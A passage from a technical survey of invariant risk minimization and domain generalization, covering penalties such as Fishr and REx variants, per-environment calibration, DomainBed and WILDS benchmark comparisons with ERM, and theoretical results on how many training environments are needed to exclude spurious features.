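$$\frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_e \| v^e - \bar{v} \|^2.$$

The gradient of each example's loss with respect to a classifier's constant term is the example's prediction error. The mean square of these gradients is therefore the squared-error risk, and matching it between environments serves the same purpose as V-REx. The gradient variances also approximate the curvature of the risk, so Fishr is meant to match how sharply the risk rises in each environment when the weights change.

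Fishr enforces equal risk, one of the four kinds of invariance, and a further condition. Like REx, it has trouble when the noise differs between environments. For the causal rule in the original hospitals, the gradient variance for the weight on the exposure is 400 in one and 1,600 in the other. Even if the noise were the same, a wider spread of exposures in one hospital would raise its gradient variance.

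Ramé and colleagues tested Fishr on Colored MNIST with the settings tuned for IRM. It reached 71.2% test accuracy, compared with 67.2% for V-REx, 65.6% for IRM and 14.0% for ERM. As expected from the theory, it also reduced the squared difference in risk between the training environments, from 0.01 under ERM to about 0.000004. Computing the penalty only for the last layer gave 69.5% accuracy, and on larger image data this version added 3% to 7% to the training time.

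### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 90% of the patients it gives a 0.9 chance of illness are ill. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) requires calibration within each environment. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals. The color classifier for Colored MNIST has the same defect. Its 85% confidence matches its accuracy on the pooled data, but its accuracy is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other.

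If $f$ is calibrated in every environment, then $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid f(X^e)]$ is the same function of $f$ in all of them. Conversely, Wald and colleagues prove that if the function is stable in this way, one can relabel the outputs of $f$ to make it calibrated everywhere without raising its squared error in any environment. This stability is IRM's original condition, with the prediction $f(X)$ as the only feature. It is stricter than the IRMv1 penalty, which penalizes $f$ only when making all predictions more confident, or all less confident, would lower the risk in some environment.

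For a yes-or-no target, unequal noise is not a separate problem, because the mean determines the whole distribution. For a numerical target, Wald and colleagues also require the predicted variance to be correct, which excludes the causal rule in the original hospitals.

Calibration can provably remove spurious features entirely in some models with Gaussian features. In one such model, the label influences all the features, and the environment changes the distribution of $d$ of them. A linear classifier calibrated in more than $2d$ sufficiently varied environments gives those $d$ features zero weight. With two spurious features, this guarantee requires at least five environments. The setting has no hidden variables, and the environment does not act directly on the label.

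A model can be calibrated without being accurate. If it gives everyone the average risk of illness, it is calibrated wherever that average holds, but its predictions don't distinguish people at high risk from people at low risk. Wald and colleagues therefore train with the usual loss and add calibration, either as a penalty during training or as a correction to the finished model. Calibration can also help in choosing among trained models. Wald and colleagues report better accuracy in new environments on Colored MNIST and on four data sets from WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts.

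### Extrapolating the IRM penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, apply the idea behind REx to the IRMv1 penalty instead of the risk. They argue that IRMv1 gives weak protection against spurious features when the training environments are similar. They prove that, under a smoothness condition, a low total risk implies a low penalty, so a model can rely on a spurious feature and incur little penalty if that feature predicts well enough in training.

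Extrapolation relies on a quantity that is linear in the data distribution, which the square of an average gradient is not. Yoshida and Slavakis therefore square the gradient for each example and then take the average:

$$J^e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, \ell(w \cdot \Phi(X^e), Y^e)\big)^2\Big].$$

This penalty is never smaller than the original. One version, mm-IRMv1, penalizes the worst weighted combination of the $J^e$, allowing negative weights. The other, v-IRMv1, penalizes their sum plus a multiple of their variance.

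With this change, the penalty no longer enforces IRM's stable relation exactly, because $J^e$ is generally not zero for an invariant predictor. In the original hospitals, the causal rule has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, but its $J^e$ is 400 in one hospital and 1,600 in the other. For the pooled fit, the values are only about 73 and 148, so both versions of the new penalty penalize the causal rule more than the pooled fit.

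Equal noise in the target doesn't make $J^e$ zero either. In one simulation by Yoshida and Slavakis, where that noise has variance 1 in both environments, $J^e$ for the causal rule is 0.8 in one and 20 in the other. Even so, mm-IRMv1 came closer to the causal rule than IRMv1, with an average squared error of 0.22 rather than 0.80 in the causal weights and 0.21 rather than 0.46 in the spurious weights. Yoshida and Slavakis also trained image classifiers on two colored data sets and two collections of ordinary images, PACS and VLCS. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

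| Data set | ERM | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 66.8 |
| Colored Fashion MNIST | 28.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 73.5 |
| PACS | 76.7 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| VLCS | 57.7 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| Average | 48.4 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 68.0 |

On average, v-IRMv1 scored 1.1 points higher than IRMv1 and 20.9 higher than ERM. Nearly all of the advantage over ERM comes from the colored data sets, where the researchers used data from the test environment to choose the settings. On PACS and VLCS, where they chose the settings using only training environments, v-IRMv1 was within a point of ERM.

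## The case for ordinary training: benchmark comparisons

Most image tests in which an invariance penalty beats ERM by a wide margin use artificially colored pictures. On ordinary photographs the advantage largely disappears, and many researchers have concluded that well-tuned ERM is as good as any specialized method. The best-known evidence comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who introduced IRM, compared fourteen methods under the same conditions and found that none clearly improved on ERM. In November 2026, Lopez-Paz wrote that the empirical evidence for IRM as a superior alternative to ERM "was limited".

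### Why pooling may be enough

ERM minimizes average loss, so a feature gets weight only if it helps on average across the training environments. When a feature predicts one label in some environments and the other label elsewhere, the two effects cancel in the pooled data and ERM gives it little weight. Training on varied data therefore already reduces ERM's reliance on unstable features. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* adds that, for complex nonlinear data, an invariance penalty works only if the training environments cover the space of features, in which case ERM generalizes just as well.

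On Colored MNIST, one contrary training environment was enough to make ERM stop using color, which left IRM's penalty almost nothing to correct. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a version with three environments, in which the color matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of the images, and tested on each in turn after training on the other two. When they tested on the 10% environment, color had matched the label in 85% of the training images, and ERM scored 10.0%. When they tested on the 90% environment, color had matched the label in only 45% of the training images. ERM then scored 71.7% and IRM 72.5%, close to the 75% that a perfect digit classifier would get. On the 80% environment, ERM scored 72.9% and IRM 73.3%.

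This defense of ERM fails when the unstable relation has the same direction in every environment. In the original two-hospital example, ERM relies mostly on the test reading however the hospitals are weighted, and adding more hospitals of the same kind would not change that. ERM may also need more variety than a specialized method, as it did compared with Fish in Shi and colleagues' shapes task.

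Defenders of ERM also point out that a penalty moves the model away from the best fit to the training data, which lowers accuracy whenever the discarded features would have stayed useful. The penalty also adds settings that are hard to choose.

### DomainBed

Earlier papers on domain generalization, or training for unseen environments, used different networks, data sets and tuning procedures, so nobody could tell whether a better score came from the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, an open-source program that runs every method in the same way. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) credits it with giving the field a common protocol.

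DomainBed has seven image data sets. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, whose environments are six angles of rotation, consist of handwritten digits. The other five are:

- PACS: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object.
- VLCS: four collections of photographs.
- Office-Home: 65 kinds of object in four styles.
- Terra Incognita: wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations.
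- DomainNet: 586,575 images in 345 classes and six styles.

The fourteen methods include ERM, IRM, V-REx, training for the worst environment, and CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features between environments. For every dataset except the digits, training starts from ResNet-50, a network already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and the program randomly crops and flips the images and changes their colors.

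For each test environment, each method gets 20 random draws of its settings, including shared ones such as the learning rate. For IRM and V-REx, the penalty weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0.1 to 100,000, and the number of training steps before the penalty takes effect ranges from 1 to 10,000. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times with new random choices, so their error bars include variation from the random search. In total they trained 58,000 networks. ERM has fewer settings to tune, so 20 draws cover its options more thoroughly than IRM's, but they found that extra draws did not improve results significantly.

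They chose among the 20 draws in three ways. The table gives the average test accuracy, in percent, over all seven data sets. The standard errors are calculated from the published ones for each data set, assuming these are independent.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 66.6 ± 0.3 | 65.4 ± 0.5 | 65.6 ± 0.4 |
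| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.2 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.9 | 60.6 ± 0.8 |
| Held-out images from the test environment | 68.7 ± 0.1 | 66.9 ± 0.9 | 68.2 ± 0.6 |

ERM has the highest average of the three in every row. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point, which slightly overstates their results. When they left out each training environment in turn, CORAL averaged 65.0%, 1.8 points more than ERM. But no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, and they advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL.

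DomainNet accounts for nearly all the gap between ERM and the two penalties in the first row. ERM scored 40.9 ± 0.1 there, IRM 33.9 ± 2.8 and V-REx 33.6 ± 2.9. Over the other six data sets, all three averages lie between 70.6% and 71.0%. DomainBed is therefore stronger evidence that the penalties don't help on these images than that they do harm. Critics reply that invariance doesn't matter for the kind of shift in most of these data sets, since turning a photograph of a dog into a cartoon doesn't change what the label means.

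The size of the network mattered more than the method. Replacing the smaller ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points. Some earlier work had used smaller networks, which helps explain why ERM averaged 81.9% on four data sets, compared with an average of 81.6% for the best earlier method on each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that whatever improves accuracy in familiar environments is a dominant factor in improving it in new ones.

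### Choosing λ without test data

Someone who trains IRM with 20 values of $\lambda$ has 20 models and must pick one. They can't choose by training risk, because raising $\lambda$ never lowers the minimum achievable training risk. In the original two-hospital example, the average squared error is 0.94 at $\lambda = 0$, about 9 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$, and 15 for the causal rule. New patients from the same two hospitals would give the same ranking, so validating on them selects $\lambda = 0$, which is ERM.

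The penalty doesn't help in choosing $\lambda$ either, because it falls as $\lambda$ rises and is zero for a model that predicts zero for everyone. ICP avoids this difficulty because its level $\alpha$ is an error rate that the user can fix in advance, and $\gamma$ in anchor regression at least corresponds to the size of a shift, but IRM's $\lambda$ has no such interpretation.

In an earlier version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) describe choosing a method's settings as "a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model". Every way of choosing them relies on an assumption about the test environment. Validating on held-out images from the training environments assumes that the test images will be similar. Leaving out one training environment at a time assumes that the test environment differs from the training ones about as much as they differ from one another. Gulrajani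 and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete if it doesn't specify how to choose its settings.

Choosing with labeled test data needs no such assumption, but it defeats the purpose of the comparison, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a valid benchmark. They include it to check whether good settings exist, and they allow only one look at the test data per draw, at the end of training. On Colored MNIST, choosing this way changes the result substantially. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three test environments.

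| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.1 |
| Each training environment, left out in turn | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 40.3 ± 4.2 | 36.9 ± 0.3 |
| Held-out images from the test environment | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 67.0 ± 1.3 |

All three methods scored about 10% when tested on the environment where color usually indicates the wrong label. On held-out images from the two training environments, color predicts the label better than the digit does, so validation selects a network that relies on color even if one of the 20 draws produced a network that relies on the digit.

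Choosing settings by leaving out a training environment works even worse. With one environment reserved for testing and another left out, only one remains for training, so IRM has no second environment to compare it with. When one of the two training environments has the reversed color, a network trained on either one learns a color rule that is right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other. A network that has learned nothing scores 50%, so this procedure can favor settings under which training fails. That probably explains ERM's average of 36.7%, which is what a model would score by guessing in two test environments and following color in the third.

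When test data are used for model selection, IRM beats ERM by 10 points and V-REx beats it by 9. The penalties can produce a model that relies mostly on the digit, but that model can't be identified from the training environments alone. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* likewise calls on researchers to stop tuning on the test set. Anyone with enough labeled data from the new environment to choose $\lambda$ could also train on those data.

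### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten data sets with shifts that occur in real applications, such as a change of hospital or camera. It included only data sets on which the shift substantially lowered ERM's performance, so a better method had room to improve. The table shows six of them, with scores as percentages and spreads as standard deviations over at least three runs.

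| Task | What changes | ERM without the shift | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 64.2 ± 8.1 |
| Animals in photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 ± 1.3 | 15.1 ± 4.9 |
| Ratings from product reviews | User | 71.9 | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 52.4 ± 0.8 |
| Land use in satellite images | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 ± 1.3 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Laboratory batch | 39.8 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 8.2 ± 1.1 |
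| Toxic online comments | Demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |

The animal scores are F1 scores, which penalize both missed animals and false identifications, and the rest are accuracies. For reviews, the ERM and IRM columns give the accuracy for a user at the 10th percentile. For satellite images and comments, they give the accuracy for the worst region or group.

Koh and colleagues tested both IRM and ERM on nine data sets, and IRM scored lower on eight of them. Some of these differences, including the one for tumors, are small compared with the spread between runs. IRM scored higher only on toxic comments, where its runs also used extra examples from a group that is rare in the data. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to those examples. They did not test REx.

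Koh and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using environments that appeared in neither the training nor the test data, such as separate cameras for the animal photographs. This worked at least as well as validating on environments seen in training, whereas in DomainBed validating on held-out environments did worse. One possible reason is that WILDS usually has many more environments, for example 323 cameras, compared with four locations in Terra Incognita.

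IRM therefore did worse than ERM even when its settings were chosen using unseen environments. But the largest gaps probably reflect tuning as much as the penalty. With a small enough $\lambda$, IRM is nearly the same as ERM, so a fall from 30% to 8% on the cell images suggests that the search didn't include such a value or that the training runs differed in some other way.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

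More recent results are mixed. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, compared their own method with ERM, IRM and several others, using a pretrained ResNet-50 and 20 randomly drawn settings. Waterbirds has pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, and Spawrious has computer-generated dogs whose backgrounds change between training and testing. A group is a combination of a label and a background or color. The table gives accuracy in percent.

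| Data set | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0 ± 2.9 | 65.1 ± 1.1 | 25.1 ± 2.5 | 64.6 ± 0.9 |
| Waterbirds | 62.9 ± 15.8 | 89.2 ± 2.4 | 23.7 ± 21.1 | 84.4 ± 3.0 |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0 ± 1.1 | 93.0 ± 1.3 | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 86.2 ± 3.1 |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 54.9 ± 2.5 | 35.2 ± 2.3 |

These differences aren't due to the penalty alone. The IRM runs drew equally from every environment, while the ERM runs drew at random from the pooled data. Three methods that match feature distributions used the same sampling as IRM and reached 90% to 91% on Waterbirds, so the sampling may account for much of IRM's gain there. On the hard version of Spawrious, the same three methods scored about 77%, level with ERM, so IRM's 13-point deficit on that task is more likely to come from its penalty or from the value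 of $\lambda$.

Yoshida and Slavakis also tested two newer variants of IRM with ResNet-18. One uses Bayesian inference to reduce overfitting, and the other returns to a simplified form of IRM's original nested optimization. They scored 76.3 ± 2.2 and 71.3 ± 1.9 on PACS, so neither improved on ERM. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, followed a similar pattern. IRMv1 reduced this gap from 58 points to 10 on Colored MNIST, but its gap on PACS was 15 points, slightly larger than ERM's 13.

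IRM did better in a test on time series from drilling. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) used one-minute sequences of surface measurements to predict how severely a drill bit was alternating between jamming and spinning free. They treated each well as an environment and tested on wells not used for training. IRM improved on the baseline model by 8%, and an adversarial method that matches the distribution of features between wells improved on the baseline by 10%. Further training on a small amount of labeled data from the new well raised performance again.

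## When stability in training implies stability elsewhere

Invariance penalties help little on ordinary photographs, and benchmarks can't show why, because nobody knows exactly which features of a photograph are spurious. Theorists therefore study simple models in which they specify the spurious features themselves. They ask how many training environments a method needs before a relation that is stable in all of them must also be stable in new ones. IRM on linear data usually needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions. Other methods need fewer, but they assume more about how environments differ.

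### The original guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models. They assume that the target is a linear function of some invariant variables plus independent noise, and that the inputs are a fixed linear mixture of invariant and spurious variables. Let $d$ be the dimension of the inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation $\Phi$, meaning the number of independent features it keeps. Suppose one predictor on $\Phi$ is optimal in each of more than

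$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and these environments are in "linear general position". The same predictor is then optimal, given $\Phi$, in every environment the model allows.

Linear general position means roughly that no environment is redundant. Two random halves of one data set are redundant because they have the same distribution. Each non-redundant environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the condition fails only on a set of measure zero, meaning only by coincidence.

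With 100 inputs, the theorem requires more than 199 environments if $\Phi$ keeps one feature and more than 52 if it keeps 50. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. In the original two-hospital example, $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so the theorem requires more than three hospitals, although two are enough to identify the causal rule. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and note that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

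IRM's objective doesn't favor a high-rank $\Phi$, so a user can't know in advance how many environments are enough. The theorem doesn't cover what IRM returns when there are too few. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations, but couldn't find a suitable version of the general position assumption.

### Fewer environments than spurious dimensions

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski give an exact threshold for a model of classification. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. It determines the averages of the invariant features $z_c$ and of the $d_s$ spurious features $z_s$:

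$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu^e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_s).$$

Only $\mu^e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ change between environments. The model receives the mixture $x$, and the function $f$ never maps two different sets of features to the same input. Each of the $m$ training environments has unlimited data.

For linear $f$, if $m > d_s$, then except in coincidental cases, every useful linear representation that meets IRM's constraint excludes the spurious features. If $m \le d_s$ and the means $\mu^e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features also meets the constraint. Its training risk is lower than that of the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on IRM's objective.

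The reason is that a weighted sum of spurious features can look stable even when none of the features is. Let $p$ be a vector of length 1 and consider the single feature $p \cdot z_s$. The best weight on it in environment $e$ is $2\,p \cdot \mu^e / \sigma_e^2$. This weight is the same everywhere if, for some constant $c$,

$$p \cdot \mu^e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

These are $m$ linear equations in $d_s$ unknowns. With linearly independent means, they have a solution with nonzero $c$.

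For example, suppose two spurious features have variance 1, and their means are $(2, 0)$ in one environment and $(0, 1)$ in the other. Each feature predicts the label in one environment and is useless in the other. But combining them along the direction $p = (1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$ gives a feature with mean $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.894$ and variance 1 in both environments, so no test on this combined feature can distinguish the two. In a new environment where the means are $(-2, 0)$, however, the combined feature has mean $-0.894$ and points to the wrong label.

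Now add one invariant feature with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and let the two labels be equally common.

| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Combined spurious feature | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| Both | 84.7% | 29.6% |

All three rules satisfy IRM's constraint, and IRM selects the last because it has the lowest training risk. REx has the same problem, since each rule's risk is the same in both training environments and so incurs no penalty. In general, the REx version of the threshold result requires equal variances, as in this example.

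A third environment with mean $(1, 1)$ would show that the combined feature is unstable, because its mean there is 1.34 rather than 0.894. No other direction would look stable in all three environments. A third environment with mean $(1, 0.5)$ would not help, because it lies halfway between the first two and the combined feature's mean is again 0.894. General position rules out this kind of redundancy.

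The second row of the table is an instance of another theorem in the same paper. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. In simulations with unit variance, this remained likely until the number of environments approached the number of spurious dimensions ($d_s$) minus the number of invariant dimensions. With 1,000 spurious and 50 invariant dimensions, that would be about 950 environments.

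Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold by training IRM on data with six spurious dimensions. With up to six environments, IRM usually did about as badly as ERM once the spurious correlations reversed. With more than six, it behaved much like the best invariant predictor. Training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully. The threshold also fits IRM's success on Colored MNIST, which has one spurious feature, color, and two training environments. Photographs probably have many more spurious dimensions, and PACS has only four environments in total.

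### Nonlinear data

When $f$ is nonlinear, counting environments no longer helps. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that is almost perfectly invariant in training but behaves like ERM in sufficiently different environments. With all spurious variances equal to 1, the construction is:

1. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon\, d_s}$, with $\epsilon > 1$, around each training mean $\mu^e$ and around its negative, where the cases with label −1 are centered.
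2. For cases whose spurious features fall inside a ball, let $\Phi$ output only the invariant features.
3. For all other cases, let $\Phi$ output every feature, and use the weights that ERM would choose.

In high dimensions, nearly all points from a Gaussian distribution lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_s}$ from its mean. The balls therefore contain almost all the training data, and the fraction outside them is at most

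$$p_\epsilon = \exp\!\big(-d_s \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big).$$

With 1,000 spurious dimensions and $\epsilon = 1.5$, the predictor differs from the truly invariant one in about 3 of every 100 trillion cases, so no realistic sample would contain such a case. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of this fraction, so it is practically zero.

Suppose the spurious mean in a new environment is at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ from the center of every ball. The predictor then matches ERM on all but a fraction

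$$q = \frac{2m}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\, e^{-\delta^2}$$

of new cases. With ten training environments and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is about 0.0005. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the error rate exceeds $0.975 - q$, whereas guessing between two equally common labels gives an error rate of 0.5. This last step assumes that ERM's weights on the spurious features work reasonably well in each training environment. An exact reversal of a single training environment wouldn't cause the failure, because its cases would still fall inside the balls.

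REx also fails to rule out this predictor. The predictor's error rate can differ between training environments only because of cases outside the balls, so the variance of the error rates is at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the penalties can't rule it out, but not that training a network would find it. Little in the training data would lead a network to learn a rule that switches at the edge of a ball containing all of that data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the construction also relies on training environments that barely overlap, so that $\Phi$ can in effect memorize them. The theorem mainly implies that any guarantee for nonlinear IRM needs further assumptions about the environments or the network.

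### Environments that vary smoothly

One such assumption is that all environments belong to a family described by a few numbers. In Colored MNIST, for example, the share of reversed colors describes each environment completely. Kamath and colleagues ask when a predictor that is invariant across some environments in such a family is invariant across all of them.

Invariance across training environments doesn't guarantee invariance elsewhere, even when the environments vary continuously. In one counterexample, environments change continuously with a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1, yet a predictor can be invariant for every $\theta$ below 1/4 and fail to be invariant above it. Even infinitely many training environments below 1/4 would not reveal this failure.

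The result changes if every probability is an analytic function of $\theta$. Such a function equals its power series near each point, so its values on a short interval determine it everywhere. For inputs and targets with finitely many possible values, Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough for the full version of IRM. For any representation, the difference between the expected targets in two environments is also analytic, so it is either always zero or almost never zero. Because there are only finitely many representations to check, almost any pair of environments reveals all the unstable ones.

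For the simplified constraint behind IRMv1, the proof requires a continuous range of training environments instead of two. The proof for the full constraint also requires a continuous range when the inputs can take infinitely many values. Colored MNIST meets the analytic condition if we reduce each image to its digit class and color, because the probabilities are then linear in the share of reversed colors. Data from a hospital that replaces its scanner may not meet the condition, because the change can be abrupt.

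Even when IRM identifies the invariant predictors, it may not choose the best one. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each equal to −1, 0 or 1, and a label of 1 or −1. In every environment, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$. Both rules are invariant, but no invariant rule uses both inputs. Half the mean squared error is 0.47 for the first rule and $0.47 + 0.09\theta$ for the second, where $\theta$ varies by environment from −1/6 to 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second rule. But as $\theta$ approaches 1/3, that rule's error approaches the error of always predicting zero.

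### Support overlap and the information bottleneck

The support of a feature is the set of values it can take. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that support matters much more for classification than for regression. A linear regression can determine a slope from a narrow range of values and extend it to others, but a classifier only learns which side of a boundary each case is on.

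Suppose that every tumor in the training hospitals is either smaller than 1 cm or larger than 3 cm, and only the larger ones are malignant. Any cutoff between 1 and 3 cm fits the data perfectly. If a new hospital has patients with 2 cm tumors, the training data cannot determine which cutoff is right. Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear classification. If the invariant features are bounded and leave a gap at the true boundary in training, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error when those features may take new values elsewhere.

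Even when the invariant features take no new values in new environments, ERM and IRM can both fail if the spurious features can take new values. If combinations of invariant and spurious features take no new values either, both methods succeed, even if they give the spurious features some weight.

A predictor can be stable in every training environment and still fail in a new one. Suppose the label equals an invariant feature that is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature matches it with a probability that varies between environments. A rule that predicts 1 when the invariant feature plus half the spurious feature exceeds 0.75 makes no errors in any training environment. It therefore satisfies IRM's constraint for the error rate, and adding more environments of this kind can't reveal the problem. But if the spurious feature equals 3 in a new environment, the rule always predicts 1.

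Ahuja and colleagues call invariant features "fully informative" if the rest of the input gives no further information about the label. They argue that this describes most data sets labeled by people, since someone labeling a cow looks at the cow and ignores the grass. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the digit is only partially informative because color helps predict which labels were flipped.

The proposed remedy for the fully informative case is the information bottleneck, which favors the representation with the least information, measured by entropy, that still predicts well. In the example above, suppose the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and the labels are equally common. Keeping both features takes 1.47 bits, and keeping only the invariant one takes 1 bit. Both representations allow perfect prediction, so the bottleneck drops the spurious feature.

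The bottleneck alone can also make the wrong choice. If the label depends on two invariant features and some noise, a single spurious feature may predict it better in training and have lower entropy. An invariance penalty is then necessary as well. Ahuja and colleagues combine the two in an objective called IB-IRM:

$$\sum_e \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 + \kappa\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big).$$

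The last term uses the variance of the output because entropy is hard to optimize directly. For a given variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, so reducing the variance lowers an upper bound on the entropy. Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the invariance penalty and gives IB-ERM.

For linear classification with fully informative features, Ahuja and colleagues prove that every solution to the original bottleneck problem, which uses entropy instead of variance, is correct. They assume that the invariant features are bounded, leave a gap at the decision boundary and take no new values outside training. They also assume that, in training, the spurious features are a linear function of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. For linear regression with partially informative features, the guarantees for IB-IRM and IRM both require more than $2d$ environments in general position.

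The table gives error rates in percent on two artificial problems.

| Invariant features | Environments | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 42 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37 | 46 | 2 | 43 |
| Partially informative | 3 | 48 | 48 | 49 | 48 |
| Partially informative | 6 | 33 | 14 | 26 | 19 |

The bottleneck solves the fully informative problem and IRM's penalty helps with the partially informative one, as expected from the theory. But with six environments, IB-IRM loses almost all its advantage on the fully informative problem. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when nobody knows which case applies, because it is the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both. These results suggest that the guarantee doesn't reliably carry over to training, where the user must also balance two penalties.

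### Getting by with fewer environments

The threshold of $d_s$ is a limitation of IRM and doesn't apply to every method. IRM compares only the best predictor in each environment and ignores other differences in the data. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses those differences directly. It keeps the Gaussian model with linear $f$ and assumes that the number of invariant dimensions is known.

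Their first method, ISR-Mean, averages the inputs with label 1 in each environment and finds the directions in which these averages don't vary. It keeps as many of those directions as there are invariant dimensions, then trains an ordinary classifier on them. In the worked example, listing the invariant feature first, the averages are $(0.5, 2, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 1)$. They don't vary along the correct direction, $(1, 0, 0)$, but they also don't vary along $(0, 1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$, the direction that misled IRM. A third environment with average $(0.5, 1, 1)$ leaves only the correct direction. ISR-Mean therefore needs $d_s + 1$ environments, as IRM does. Its advantage is that standard algorithms reliably solve each step, whereas IRM's training can get stuck.

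The second method, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments, provided the spurious features have different variances in them. It subtracts the covariance of the inputs with label 1 in one environment from that in the other. This cancels the contribution of the invariant features and leaves a matrix that is nonzero only in spurious directions. If the spurious variances in the worked example were 1 and 4, the difference would be 3 for each spurious feature and 0 for the invariant one. IRM would still fail on the same data, because the best weight on the direction $(1, 8)/\sqrt{65}$ is 0.496 in both environments. When the variances are equal, as in the original example, the difference is zero and ISR-Cov cannot identify the spurious directions.

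Real images don't follow this linear model. Wang and colleagues therefore applied both methods to features from trained networks, using two image data sets and one text data set. ISR-Mean consistently improved accuracy for the worst-off group, but the theorems don't cover this use.

Having more than two classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that about $d_s/k + 1$ environments are enough for $k$ classes, because each class supplies its own set of averages. With $d_s = 100$ spurious dimensions and $k = 10$ classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. Their regression version needs $d_s + 1$ environments.

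In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) give an algorithm that needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of $d_s$. They assume that random noise perturbs the covariance of the spurious features independently in each environment, and that the number of invariant dimensions is known. The algorithm divides the environments into groups and uses one group per round. Each round finds the largest set of directions in which the features have the same second moments, given the label, in every environment of the group, and discards the rest.

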